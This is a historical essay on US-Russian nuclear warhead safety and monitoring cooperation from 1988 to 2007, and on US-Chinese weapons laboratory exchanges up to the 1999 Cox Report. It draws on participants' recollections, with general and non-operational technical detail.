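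## Russia, 1988 to 2007: building safety systems together

Russia is the only rival with which the United States has shared complex measures. Engineers from Sandia National Laboratories and a weapons institute in Moscow spent years developing a system to monitor nuclear warheads in their containers, and the Russian military tested it at one of its research centers. Some of the people who made this possible had first worked with the other side in the late 1980s, when the two countries measured each other's nuclear explosions.

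### The joint tests of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but in 1987 it had still not come into force. American officials accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure a test. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Americans wanted to run an electrical cable to within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows how large the explosion was. The Soviets wanted to record ground tremors from many miles away, which would keep foreigners far from their bombs.

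At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to design a joint experiment, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Scientists from both countries would measure one nuclear explosion in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Nevada test was on 17 August 1988. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, sat in the control room with seven Soviet nuclear scientists and worried that the American bomb would fizzle, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*.

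This Joint Verification Experiment gave each country access to the other's very secret nuclear test site. Before the preparations began, Soviet visitors had been to the Nevada site only once, 17 years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Complete Historic Visit to U.S. Nuclear Site*. The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and bore the hole to American standards. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that American participants were surprised by how well the teams cooperated.

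*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of eleven Americans and eleven Russians who took part in the work that followed. One of the Russians, Evgeny Avrorin of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, recalled the Soviets realizing that the American cable might also pick up electromagnetic signals containing sensitive information. At first they could not explain this worry without giving some of the information away. Then the scientists found that they could filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which nobody needed to measure the explosion, so the Americans got their measurement and the Soviets did not have to say exactly what they were hiding.

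According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, this comparison of methods allowed the two governments to agree on how to verify the treaty, which came into force in 1990. The experiment gave scientists from both countries practice in working close to secrets without revealing them, though it did not make any weapon safer.

### Nunn-Lugar: protection outside the weapon

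The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and left nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as in Russia. Congress had just passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help secure these weapons. The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year.

Much of the early help was basic. In May 1992 Sandia engineers fired a bullet at an armored Kevlar blanket while Russian visitors watched, and the bullet did not go through (a photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* shows them inspecting the mark). The Russians could check a blanket themselves with the same test. Russia also received accident-response equipment and secure railcars for moving warheads.

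In *Cooperative Threat Reduction and Pakistan*, Joshi and Kassenova consider the removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the program's most important task. By the end of 1996, all the warheads in those countries had gone to Russia. By 2013, Lugar's office had counted more than 7,600 deactivated strategic warheads. The program paid for much of this work but was not its only cause, since treaties and diplomacy also required the weapons to go.

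Designing even equipment outside the weapon could require sensitive information. Sandia designed a container to protect *pits*, the plutonium cores of warheads, from fire and impact. Its engineers needed to know roughly how large Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the container, told Hecker that these were delicate issues. The Russian weapons scientist Rady Ilkaev sorted out which questions the designers needed to answer and dismissed the rest.

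### From symposia to an agreement

In December 1992 Ilkaev and other Russian specialists visited Los Alamos to discuss a storage site for material from dismantled warheads. On the sidelines they asked to talk about the dismantlement itself, which they said was proceeding as planned but might run into difficulties. Ilkaev suggested several subjects the two countries could consult on. Paul White of Los Alamos, who had met Soviet counterparts during the negotiations for the 1988 tests, reported this to Washington and got no answer.

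The American laboratories then found a way to begin without a formal agreement. In April 1993 David Nokes of Sandia proposed workshops on safety and security in general, with nothing specific to weapons. The Departments of State and Energy approved the idea. Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, had set aside $1 million of the laboratory's weapons budget for contacts with Russia. In July, six Americans, including White and Nokes, went to Ekaterinburg, where someone greeted them with the Russian word for "colleagues". They met a group of about thirty Russians led by Avrorin.

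The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Surety Technology Symposia 1993-1994* describes the four meetings that followed. More than 170 specialists went to the first, in Snezhinsk that autumn, to discuss how to assess risks and how equipment behaves in abnormal conditions such as a fire. The second, in Albuquerque, dealt with accident-resistant containers and transport. In early 1994, 23 Americans made their first visit to the laboratory at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their first bomb, for the third meeting, on hazardous materials. The last, in California, was about the safety of high explosives.

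These subjects apply to chemical plants as well as to bombs, so specialists could discuss them for a week without mentioning warheads, and they still learned how their counterparts reasoned about accidents. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk told Hecker that the workshops also showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. That may have mattered more than any technical paper, because these officers had to approve any later work.

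The Russians presented a draft agreement in October 1993. Formal negotiations began the following February and took only three short rounds. On 16 December 1994 the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the Russian minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement.

The US and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) covers safety and security while warheads are being taken apart. It also covers protecting warheads and their components "through external means", which excludes a lock or safety switch built into the warhead. The third and last subject is what the two countries should allow anyone to publish about warhead design, since neither wanted to help a third country build a bomb.

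The agreement allowed the two sides to exchange only unclassified information, which kept them outside the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on weapons data. If either side marked information as sensitive, the other had to limit access to it and keep it from third parties. A committee with members from both countries' energy and defense ministries had to approve the program by consensus, which gave each military a veto. The agreement lasted five years, and either government could leave with six months' notice. In June 1996 a further arrangement, the Moscow Protocol, added basic science such as computer modeling and the behavior of materials. That work, too, had to be unclassified and avoid direct applications to warheads, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* (2023). American laboratories used the lab-to-lab program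 as a model for their exchanges with China.

The most direct help with the warheads themselves came at a workshop on dismantlement in Sarov in June 2000. High explosive sometimes sticks to other parts of a warhead, and prying it loose is dangerous. Specialists from the Livermore laboratory explained that they dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent. Jeff Richardson of Livermore recalled the Russians announcing that the United States "has given us a gift". Like the early weapon locks, the idea could be explained in one sentence, but a Russian engineer could hardly have asked for it, or an American offered it, unless both were willing to discuss what goes wrong when they take a bomb apart.

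### TOBOS: watching warheads in their containers

After a workshop in November 1996, Sandia and the Sarov laboratory began their work on monitoring by each fitting sensors to an empty container for nuclear material and displaying the readings on the internet, according to Sandia Lab News. This let them test the sensors without showing each other a real warhead or depot.

In 1998 Sandia and its Russian counterpart, the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics in Moscow (VNIIA in Russian), began planning a larger test. VNIIA designs the non-nuclear parts of weapons. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the result, an imitation warhead depot that opened in the south of Moscow in December 1999. It was an unclassified model of what happens at a Russian military depot, so it did not reveal where the real depots were or how troops defended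 them.

VNIIA used the building to test the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS). A crane unloads a container from a truck. In the next room, staff inspect the container, verify its contents and attach a monitoring device, and the container enters the depot's inventory. They then dock it at its assigned place in the vault. Once staff have secured the vault, each device regularly reports whether its container is present and undisturbed. The reports go to an alarm station at the depot and to a second one 15 kilometers away.

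The second station makes theft by insiders harder. At an ordinary depot, a few guards working together could remove a warhead and falsify the records, and nobody would know until the next inspection. With AMIS they would also have to defeat the device on the container and deceive the people watching at the other site. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory told Hecker that a terrorist on the inside had been unthinkable in the Soviet Union but had become a threat Russia needed to plan for.

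The TOBOS project, whose name is a Russian acronym for "technologies to ensure the safety of dangerous systems," took AMIS from the imitation depot to the Russian military. It depended on the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense, which looks after Russia's warheads. After long discussions, the directorate's leaders offered a ministry research center in the north of Saint Petersburg, where the project tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, trucks and trains. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA knew of no other project under the agreement in which both countries' laboratories and militaries took an active part.

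Russian officers would not accept American hardware for monitoring warheads. A monitor sits on a warhead's container and sends out messages about it, so a transmitter hidden in one could tell a foreign intelligence service where the warhead was. As with a foreign lock, nobody could have proved that the device was harmless. According to Joshi and Kassenova, some Russians already suspected that American assistance was meant to undermine their arsenal from within.

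Russian weapons institutes and companies therefore designed AMIS, with American support. Sandia could explain what a monitoring system had to do, help plan the tests and give negative guidance on the Russian designs. It had also developed a similar system, T-1. Sandia and VNIIA exchanged systems, with VNIIA testing T-1 in Moscow and Sandia testing AMIS. Each learned that the other's system worked and did much the same job. Russia could benefit from the comparison without putting the American system on a warhead.

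Both sides avoided discussing the codes that authenticate a monitor's messages, data on how well their operational systems performed, and the systems' limits. Someone with the codes could send a false report that all is well. Performance data would help a thief judge the chance of being caught, and a list of limits would almost be a set of instructions. The two countries could leave out these details because a sound monitoring method does not depend on them. For example, an engineer can teach a colleague how to test a motion sensor for false alarms without saying how often the sensors at a particular depot fail.

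The monitoring system made TOBOS complex, but the two sides did not discuss the inside of a warhead. The United States gave Russia no modern permissive action link, and Russia did not ask for one in any of the recollections that Hecker collected. Still, the project went further than arms control did, and the two countries apparently found it easier to agree on how to guard warheads than to disclose how many they had. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the monitoring arrangements between them covered parts of their weapons complexes but left out warhead facilities. In 1994 the presidents agreed to exchange detailed information on their total warhead stockpiles, according to GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), but they never carried this out.

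### Resistance in both governments

Many American officials disliked the cooperation. Nokes told Hecker that the bureaucracy existed to prevent collaboration with the Russians and that many people in the agencies still saw Russia as the enemy. Every step had to go through several departments, and at first the laboratories had no funds for the cooperation. When the heads of Los Alamos and Livermore visited Russia in 1992, Sandia's director declined to go because of the political risk. In Congress, critics of Nunn-Lugar feared that if Americans paid to secure old Russian weapons, Russia would spend the savings on new ones.

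Washington also refused some Russian requests. After a meeting between Mikhailov and O'Leary, the Russians believed they would get modern high-speed computers. The Departments of State and Commerce blocked the sale. They had a good reason, since a computer that simulates how an old warhead ages can also help design a new one, but the Russians resented the decision for years.

Russian participants gave different accounts of how hard it was to get approval at home. Lev Ryabev, then a deputy minister of atomic energy, said that persuading his government was "not a major problem" because the scientists knew where the boundaries lay. Vladimir Rogachev, who signed Sarov's first contract under the agreement, remembered that some agencies balked and that there were many disagreements over details. Both may be right, because Ryabev's ministry negotiated the agreement and could decide much of it alone,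 whereas a laboratory needed security officials to approve each contract. The ministry was also cautious. When Arkady Brish, a veteran designer at VNIIA, went to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him to explain broad approaches without going into details.

Hagengruber thought American behavior made the resistance worse. He complained that companies and former officials tried to profit from the programs and that many people broke their promises. In his view, this and a stream of "nuclear tourism" led the Russian security service to take a harder line.

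### Trust, money and the Soviet collapse

The participants mostly credit trust. Avrorin called the trust gained in 1988 the most important result of the joint tests, and White said that trust grew through repeated meetings. The speed of the 1994 negotiations supports this view, as does the order of events, from general talks on risk to empty containers, an imitation depot and finally a military site. Each step let both sides see whether the other kept its word before they risked more. But the participants had spent much of their careers on the cooperation and had made friends through it. Hecker did not interview the officers who had wanted to stop it, and they might have said that Russia simply needed the money.

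Russia did need the money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admitted that his institute had two motives at first, curiosity and "materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts helped a great deal. Voznyuk disagreed that economic reasons came first, but he recalled that the scientists disguised some joint projects as Nunn-Lugar projects because that program had funds and theirs did not.

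The early lab-to-lab program involved little money. By the end of September 1993 the Americans had about 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total, or about $12,500 each. This could keep a few scientists at work when the Russian state often paid them late, but it was too little to persuade the Russian government to give up secrets it wanted to keep. Money also did not persuade Russian officers to accept American monitors. It therefore explains how much work the two sides did better than it explains how sensitive that work became.

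The timing of the work suggests that Russia did not cooperate only because it was poor. If poverty had been the only reason, Russia should have shared the most in the mid-1990s and less as its economy recovered. But TOBOS, the most ambitious project, ran mainly between 2000 and 2005, when Russian finances were improving. This evidence is not conclusive, because American funding for the program also rose around 2000. Barmakov said that his institute's interest had shifted toward scientific problems by then, just as the Americans were beginning to slow down.

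The Soviet collapse also changed what each government feared. American officials began to worry less about a Soviet attack than about a stolen Russian warhead. Russia had to bring thousands of weapons home by rail and take many of them apart, with guards whose pay was uncertain. Its leaders also wanted to show that the country was new and open. It is hard to imagine either government approving TOBOS in 1985, however well the scientists got along.

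The 1988 tests complicate this explanation, since they took place before the Soviet collapse and without American aid. But they served a treaty that both governments wanted, and they involved no help with protecting weapons. The collapse best explains why the governments permitted such help. Trust between the specialists probably allowed them to use that permission for work as sensitive as warhead storage. Scientists without that trust might have done little more than hold conferences under the same legal agreement.

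### How the cooperation ended

When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added cooperation on warhead dismantlement in what White called a "deliberately ambiguous" statement. The laboratories used it to develop ways for one country to confirm that the other was taking a warhead apart. Dozens of workshops and projects followed, but neither government has used the methods.

Several participants believe that this expansion ruined the program. Robert Huelskamp of Sandia said that the program lost its focus on safety and security, and that the link between the two defense ministries began to weaken in 2000. More American laboratories joined, including some that did not design weapons. The Russian authorities rejected a proposal to model dismantlement on computers, because the work would soon have required specifics. Vorontsova added that some projects had turned into schemes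 to create civilian jobs, which worried Rosatom, the agency that had replaced Mikhailov's ministry. Both countries had benefited equally from protecting Russian warheads from thieves, but Russia had less reason to let Americans confirm that the warheads had been destroyed, since this meant revealing something about them.

In 2003 Russian officials told the laboratories not to sign new contracts under the agreement, and in 2005 it lapsed. In 2006 the Americans proposed two more documents, one on intellectual property and one on liability, meaning who would pay if the joint work caused damage. The 1994 agreement had dealt with liability in one paragraph, which barred a country from suing over information it had received. After two years of talks, Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, proposed in 2008 dropping the expanded program and negotiating a separate agreement on basic and applied research.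 Sandia had no new projects by 2006, but in 2007 its engineers and Sarov's were still combining their tags, cameras and sensors into one monitoring system. The laboratories finished the last work by 2009.

The two governments had a real dispute over liability, but they would probably have settled it if they had badly wanted the program. The scientists still trusted each other, and specialists on both sides tried to extend the agreement but had no power to do so. By then Russia could pay for its own security and was less willing to have Americans near its weapons.

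Nunn-Lugar lasted a little longer, until a narrower agreement replaced it in June 2013. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (2013) reported that work on chemical and biological weapons would not continue, and quoted an analyst who expected the new agreement to be mostly about sharing expertise with third countries. Russia annexed Crimea the following year, and relations collapsed. Late in 2014, Russian officials told the Americans they would accept no more help protecting most of Russia's nuclear material.

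Little of this cooperation remained by early 2026. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement that required each country to dispose of 34 tons of weapons plutonium, and it withdrew in October 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Russia still has what its engineers learned and built. Sviridov said that after TOBOS the Ministry of Defense worked on installing some of the technology at its facilities. The personal contacts are harder to preserve. Nokes and White warned in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' account that the specialists who had built those contacts were retiring or dying, and that younger specialists had no occasion to meet.

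## China, 1978 to 1999: laboratory exchanges without weapon locks

China asked the United States for help with permissive action links in the early 1980s, and American officials refused. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for about three years, mostly on guarding and tracking nuclear material. The work never extended to the safety of the weapons themselves. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges stopped.

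*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and proposed the program himself, so he knows it well but has a stake in it.

### Yang Fujia and the visit to Lop Nur

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, after the Soviet Union withdrew its help. Its nuclear scientists had little contact with the West until President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. In July 1978 a delegation of twelve Chinese scientists spent two days at Los Alamos. One of them, the physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, lectured on the X-ray analysis of a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang was a real academic, but he was also close to the founders of the Chinese bomb program and later took part in a nuclear test. Few people knew this, even in China, until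 it appeared in an obituary in 2022.

Yang already had a friend at Los Alamos, Ray Nix, who had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. For the next sixteen years Yang was the main go-between for the two weapons programs. In 1988 he brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

Yang's first important guest was Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos until 1979 and had worked on the early American weapon locks. At a banquet in Washington that January, Agnew met Wang Ganchang, a physicist who had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science". Yang then invited Agnew, who gave a talk at Fudan. When Yang asked him to come again, Agnew agreed on condition that he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in China's remote northwest.

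Agnew probably made two trips to China, one to Fudan in 1980 on his way to a conference in Japan, and one to Lop Nur in 1982. Hecker's dates are confusing because he mentions a 1980 visit just before he describes Lop Nur, but he later puts Lop Nur in 1982, as does Los Alamos National Laboratory. By then Agnew ran General Atomics, a private company, and he said he went as a private citizen.

At Lop Nur, Agnew walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and took home some pieces of rock. Los Alamos wanted them because the type of rock affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. His hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and by his own account he told them very little. They also asked him to take Washington a request for help with permissive action links. Officials at the Department of Energy told him the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew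 thought this was very short-sighted.

The story depends on Agnew's memory. Hecker took it from the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (2005), conducted more than twenty years after the visit, and he cites no document that records the request or the refusal. Agnew also said in the interview that the Chinese were interested in the Mark-12A, the cone that protects an American missile warhead as it reenters the atmosphere.

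### Whether the treaty barred the locks

The treaty almost certainly did not bar this help. Its ban on helping countries acquire nuclear weapons does not cover help to China, which counts as a nuclear-weapon state even though it joined only in 1992. The separate ban on handing over weapons or control of them did not apply either, because a lock is not a weapon and China already controlled its own bombs.

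The Atomic Energy Act was a better reason to refuse. The details of American locks were classified, and although China and the United States both opposed the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, they had no defense agreement that would have let officials share such data.

The Act still allowed officials to describe the locks in general terms, as Americans had done for the Soviets in 1963 and could do for the French from 1971. This would hardly have helped China, which had asked for the locks and so already understood the general idea. Chinese engineers presumably wanted to know how to make a lock that resists tampering and doesn't fail when the weapon has to work. American engineers could not have explained that properly without revealing classified details.

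Agnew may have confused the two laws when he told the story, or the officials may have cited whichever one sounded more final. The difference mattered because Congress could amend the Act, but the United States could not change the treaty alone. If the officials did cite the treaty, they made a political choice look legally unavoidable.

### Intelligence officers among the visitors

Yang next invited John Hopkins, who led the weapons program at Los Alamos. China's suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989 delayed the trip until June 1990. Hopkins brought his wife Adele, a plutonium chemist, and three men who worked in intelligence: Terry Hawkins, an analyst at Los Alamos; Danny Stillman, who headed the laboratory's intelligence work; and Robert Daniel, who headed intelligence at the Department of Energy. The group saw Lop Nur and several sites of the China Academy of Engineering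 Physics, which designs China's warheads and has its main center at Mianyang, in Sichuan.

According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were weapons scientists in the full sense. He connects the hosts' openness with Deng Xiaoping's policy of learning from foreign countries. The hosts may also have wanted to impress their guests, because a small arsenal deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it works. But according to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), what the visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

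In February 1994 Yang brought another group to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It included General Qian Shaojun, from the military commission that supervised weapons research, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the weapons academy. They asked to see the Nevada test site, because Americans had been to Lop Nur. The Department of Energy refused, although it had welcomed Soviet scientists there in 1988.

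Hecker first went to China the following month. He had just seen the Soviet collapse leave Russian nuclear material badly protected, and he wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian center near Beijing, he found security "lax or non-existent". This was because China's nuclear scientists had been isolated for decades and had never learned modern methods, not because of a political collapse like Russia's.

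### Hecker's white paper and his four proposals

Hecker and his colleagues recorded their impressions in a white paper, dated 31 May 1994, for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy. They concluded that Chinese designers had focused on making weapons reliable and that China depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe, so a fall or a bullet might have caused a nuclear explosion. They apparently also lacked insensitive high explosive. The Americans inferred this from conversations and had not seen any Chinese designs.

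Helping with these weaknesses would have been even harder than helping with a missing lock, because an American adviser would have needed to know the whole design of a Chinese warhead. China was also working on the problem on its own, through nuclear tests. In October 1994, scientists at Mianyang told Hecker that they needed a few more tests to improve safety before a treaty banned testing.

The Chinese did not tell Hecker that they were conducting a nuclear test that same week. He learned of it later, and cites a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who writes that the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads. This work later helped China to put several warheads on one missile. China did not claim to have demonstrated a device with insensitive high explosive until its final test, in July 1996. The tests of the 1990s made Chinese warheads smaller and lighter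 as well as safer. An American who had helped make these designs safer might have found it difficult to avoid helping to reduce their size and weight.

Before the October trip, Yang told Hecker that he could deal directly with the weapons academy if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. Yang added, "no mixing." Hecker found that the academy's director could approve foreign visits and joint work on his own authority, as long as no foreign officials took part.

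At the end of the visit his hosts gave him a list of eight possible subjects, including lasers, shock waves, computational physics, environmental studies and the protection of nuclear materials. Hecker recommended four areas to Curtis:

- Scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust.
- Defense conversion, meaning civilian work for weapons institutes, preferably in sustainable development.
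- Nonproliferation, with better control and accounting of nuclear material as the highest priority.
- Nuclear weapons safety.

Hecker reported that his hosts were particularly interested in "intrinsic" safety and security, which means protection built into the weapon, although the subject was not on their written list. They may have been willing to raise it only in conversation, or Hecker, who wanted to work on it, may have given it more weight than they did.

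### How Washington narrowed the program

By then the State Department had set limits. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, one of its nonproliferation officials, had authorized contacts between the laboratories in a letter. He suggested restricting the program at first to nuclear arms control and nonproliferation, and adding other topics case by case. Prindle, who managed Sandia's work with China, describes the letter in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998).

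A group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved each topic. In December 1999, scholars brought together by Stanford University published *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), an assessment of the accusations that ended the program. It lists the topics approved in 1995: material protection, control and accounting; atmospheric science related to nonproliferation; the monitoring of nuclear materials; and the monitoring of a test ban. The officials later added export controls but never approved weapons safety or most of the basic science.

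The State Department did not want the public to think the United States was supporting Chinese nuclear weapons. Officials also worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. These worries were reasonable. Hecker himself writes that some Chinese nuclear assistance to Pakistan and Iran was still under way in 1994. Washington also wanted China to sign the test ban, and the exchange topics it approved served that aim.

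But the decision removed the first and last steps of Hecker's plan, which was to begin with basic research and move on to weapons safety once the scientists trusted each other. He could not follow up on the research they had discussed in October. The Department of Energy brought in more of its own laboratories, China brought in civilian institutes, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists. Hu Side told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. So the approved program had little to offer most of the people Hecker had hoped to reach.

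A broader program might not have lasted any longer. When Congress turned against the exchanges, their defenders could reply that nobody had discussed how to build or improve a warhead. That would have been harder to say about a workshop on one-point safety. The laboratories hoped to return to Hecker's plan after producing good results on the permitted topics, but they ran out of time.

The program was also very small. At its peak, the United States paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three laboratories. Each country covered its own costs, so Chinese institutes had no financial reason to take part, unlike Russian institutes, which had partly depended on American contracts.

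### Workshops and a vault near Beijing

The two sides' steering groups began to meet in 1995. Workshops followed in 1996 and joint projects in 1997.

One workshop, in Beijing in August 1997, covered nuclear export controls. Eighteen scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. The Americans explained how their weapons laboratories help the government decide which technologies to control, review license applications and train customs officers. A representative of the academy replied that his colleagues should do the same in China, because they knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us". China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. The workshop came too late to have prompted them, but it may have helped the scientists find a role in enforcing them.

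The main achievement was a demonstration of material protection, control and accounting at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, probably in July 1998. Johnston and colleagues date the dedication to 21 July, just after President Clinton's visit to Beijing, and Prindle, writing shortly before the event, expected it in July. Hecker dates the demonstration to June.

The demonstration used a room built like a vault, with real nuclear material inside. China supplied the material and the instruments to measure it. One of these, a neutron coincidence counter, detects neutrons that arrive almost together, as they do when a nucleus splits. The rate of these arrivals shows how much plutonium a container holds, so staff can check the amount without opening the container. Uranium emits too few neutrons for this, so a second instrument bombards it with neutrons and counts those that come out. The United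 States supplied sensors to detect intruders, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software.

The point was to show Chinese officials how the parts work together. A door sensor can detect a burglar but is no use against an employee with a pass who takes out a few grams of nuclear material at a time. Comparing regular measurements with accurate records can reveal that loss. American and Chinese scientists, including some from the weapons academy, also wrote a bilingual introduction to these methods.

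These were all basic measures, and the two countries had tried them out only at a civilian laboratory. In late 1998 they were still planning a first application at a working site, a fuel factory. They were also still agreeing on terminology. In June 1998, Chinese scientists were reviewing a joint glossary of material protection, control and accounting, which was needed because some terms were ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either safety or security. The two countries were still a long way from discussing how a lock inside a warhead might fail.

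### What each side was afraid to reveal

In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of ground tremors from mining in both countries. Monitors of a test ban need such data to tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had carried out China's tests, declined because it feared the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been.

The fear was justified. The strength of a tremor depends on the size of the explosion and on how well the ground carries the shock. Foreign stations had recorded the tremors from China's past tests, so anyone who learned more about the ground could calculate the size of those explosions more accurately. The Americans had used what they saw in the tunnels at Lop Nur for this purpose. Yet by late 1998 the joint steering group was planning work with the same institute on detecting tests by their tremors. The institute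 had apparently become less reluctant, but the project had not begun when the exchanges broke down.

China, like Russia, had reason to keep American devices away from its weapons, since a hidden transmitter could have revealed the weapons' locations. The demonstration avoided this problem because the American sensors were in a civilian building whose location was not secret. For a later project, Sandia and the weapons academy planned to adapt an American system that tracks shipments of nuclear material remotely. That project would have been more sensitive because the academy would have had to be certain that nobody else could receive the signals.

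The Americans mainly feared spying. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and briefed American scientists before each trip. Chinese guests could not enter areas used for classified work, except for a courtesy call at the director's office. American delegations in China stayed together, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even when some members knew Chinese.

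Sharing locks might also have taught China how to defeat the ones on American weapons. China was a possible enemy in a war over Taiwan, and its agents were trying to collect information on American warheads. An explanation of how a lock worked would have been more useful to them than to French engineers, who had no reason to defeat American locks.

### The Cox Report and the espionage evidence

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee, led by Christopher Cox, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October, with little more than two months left, the committee expanded its investigation to include espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Johnston and colleagues counted only 35 pages on nuclear weapons in its report of about 900 pages.

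The main evidence came from a Chinese informant who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995. He provided proof that China had detailed information on the W-88, the warhead of an American submarine missile, and some information on seven American warheads in all. The Cox committee concluded that China "has stolen design information on the United States' most advanced thermonuclear weapons", according to Arms Control Today's *Cox Report Overview*. It also criticized the laboratory exchanges, claiming that leaders of the Chinese weapons academy had visited American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence" (quoted in Di Capua, *The Cox Report and the US*, 1999).

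The committee completed a classified version of its report in January 1999 and published a shorter one in May. On 6 March, the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors later charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but not with giving any of it to China. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologized to him. The newspaper later admitted that it had not been skeptical enough of its government sources. Hecker thinks the single count understated years of serious security violations.

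In April 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence and reached a more careful judgment. It found that China had obtained classified information on American warheads by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88. This had probably sped up Chinese work by helping designers "focus down critical paths", much as a few yes-or-no answers could have helped the French. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It saw no sign yet that the information had improved China's deployed weapons.

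The Stanford group was harder on the committee. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote its chapter on nuclear weapons, argued that the committee had not shown how much China had learned by spying and how much from public sources or its own research. The committee also made simple mistakes, such as writing that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds. But the Stanford group accepted that the informant's document would be evidence of Chinese access to secrets if it contained anything that was not already public. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", according to the Arms Control Association. That denial is hard to believe after the Jeremiah panel's findings.

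Even if China stole warhead secrets, the laboratory exchanges were not necessarily to blame. The informant came forward in 1995, and the workshops began in 1996, so the information he revealed cannot have come from them. It could have come from earlier visits, but nobody has published evidence of this. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford group's chapter on the exchanges, maintained that they never came close to anything useful for Chinese weapons. He handled Chinese affairs in an arms control group at Livermore and was defending his own program. The Jeremiah panel, which had no such interest, advised the government to assess contacts between the laboratories separately because they might be valuable for safety and for control over nuclear weapons. Hecker writes that the government, and Congress in particular, ignored this advice.

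China formally broke off the exchanges. In February 1999 the Northwest Institute postponed its project on detecting tests, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy put off a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, China's senior arms control diplomat, canceled his attendance at a meeting at Sandia because a Chinese official's presence would only inflame passions further. The Chinese government then ended all contacts with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. American agencies and Congress also strongly discouraged such contacts. Later attempts to resume the program had to go mainly through civilian institutes.

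### What China wanted from the laboratories

One view is that China wanted help making its weapons safer, and wanted locks above all. The request to Agnew supports this view, as does the interest in built-in safety that Hecker reported in 1994, when Chinese specialists also made "some overtures" about working together on weapons safety and security. If this view is right, the United States twice missed a chance to reduce the risk of a Chinese nuclear weapons accident or unauthorized launch.

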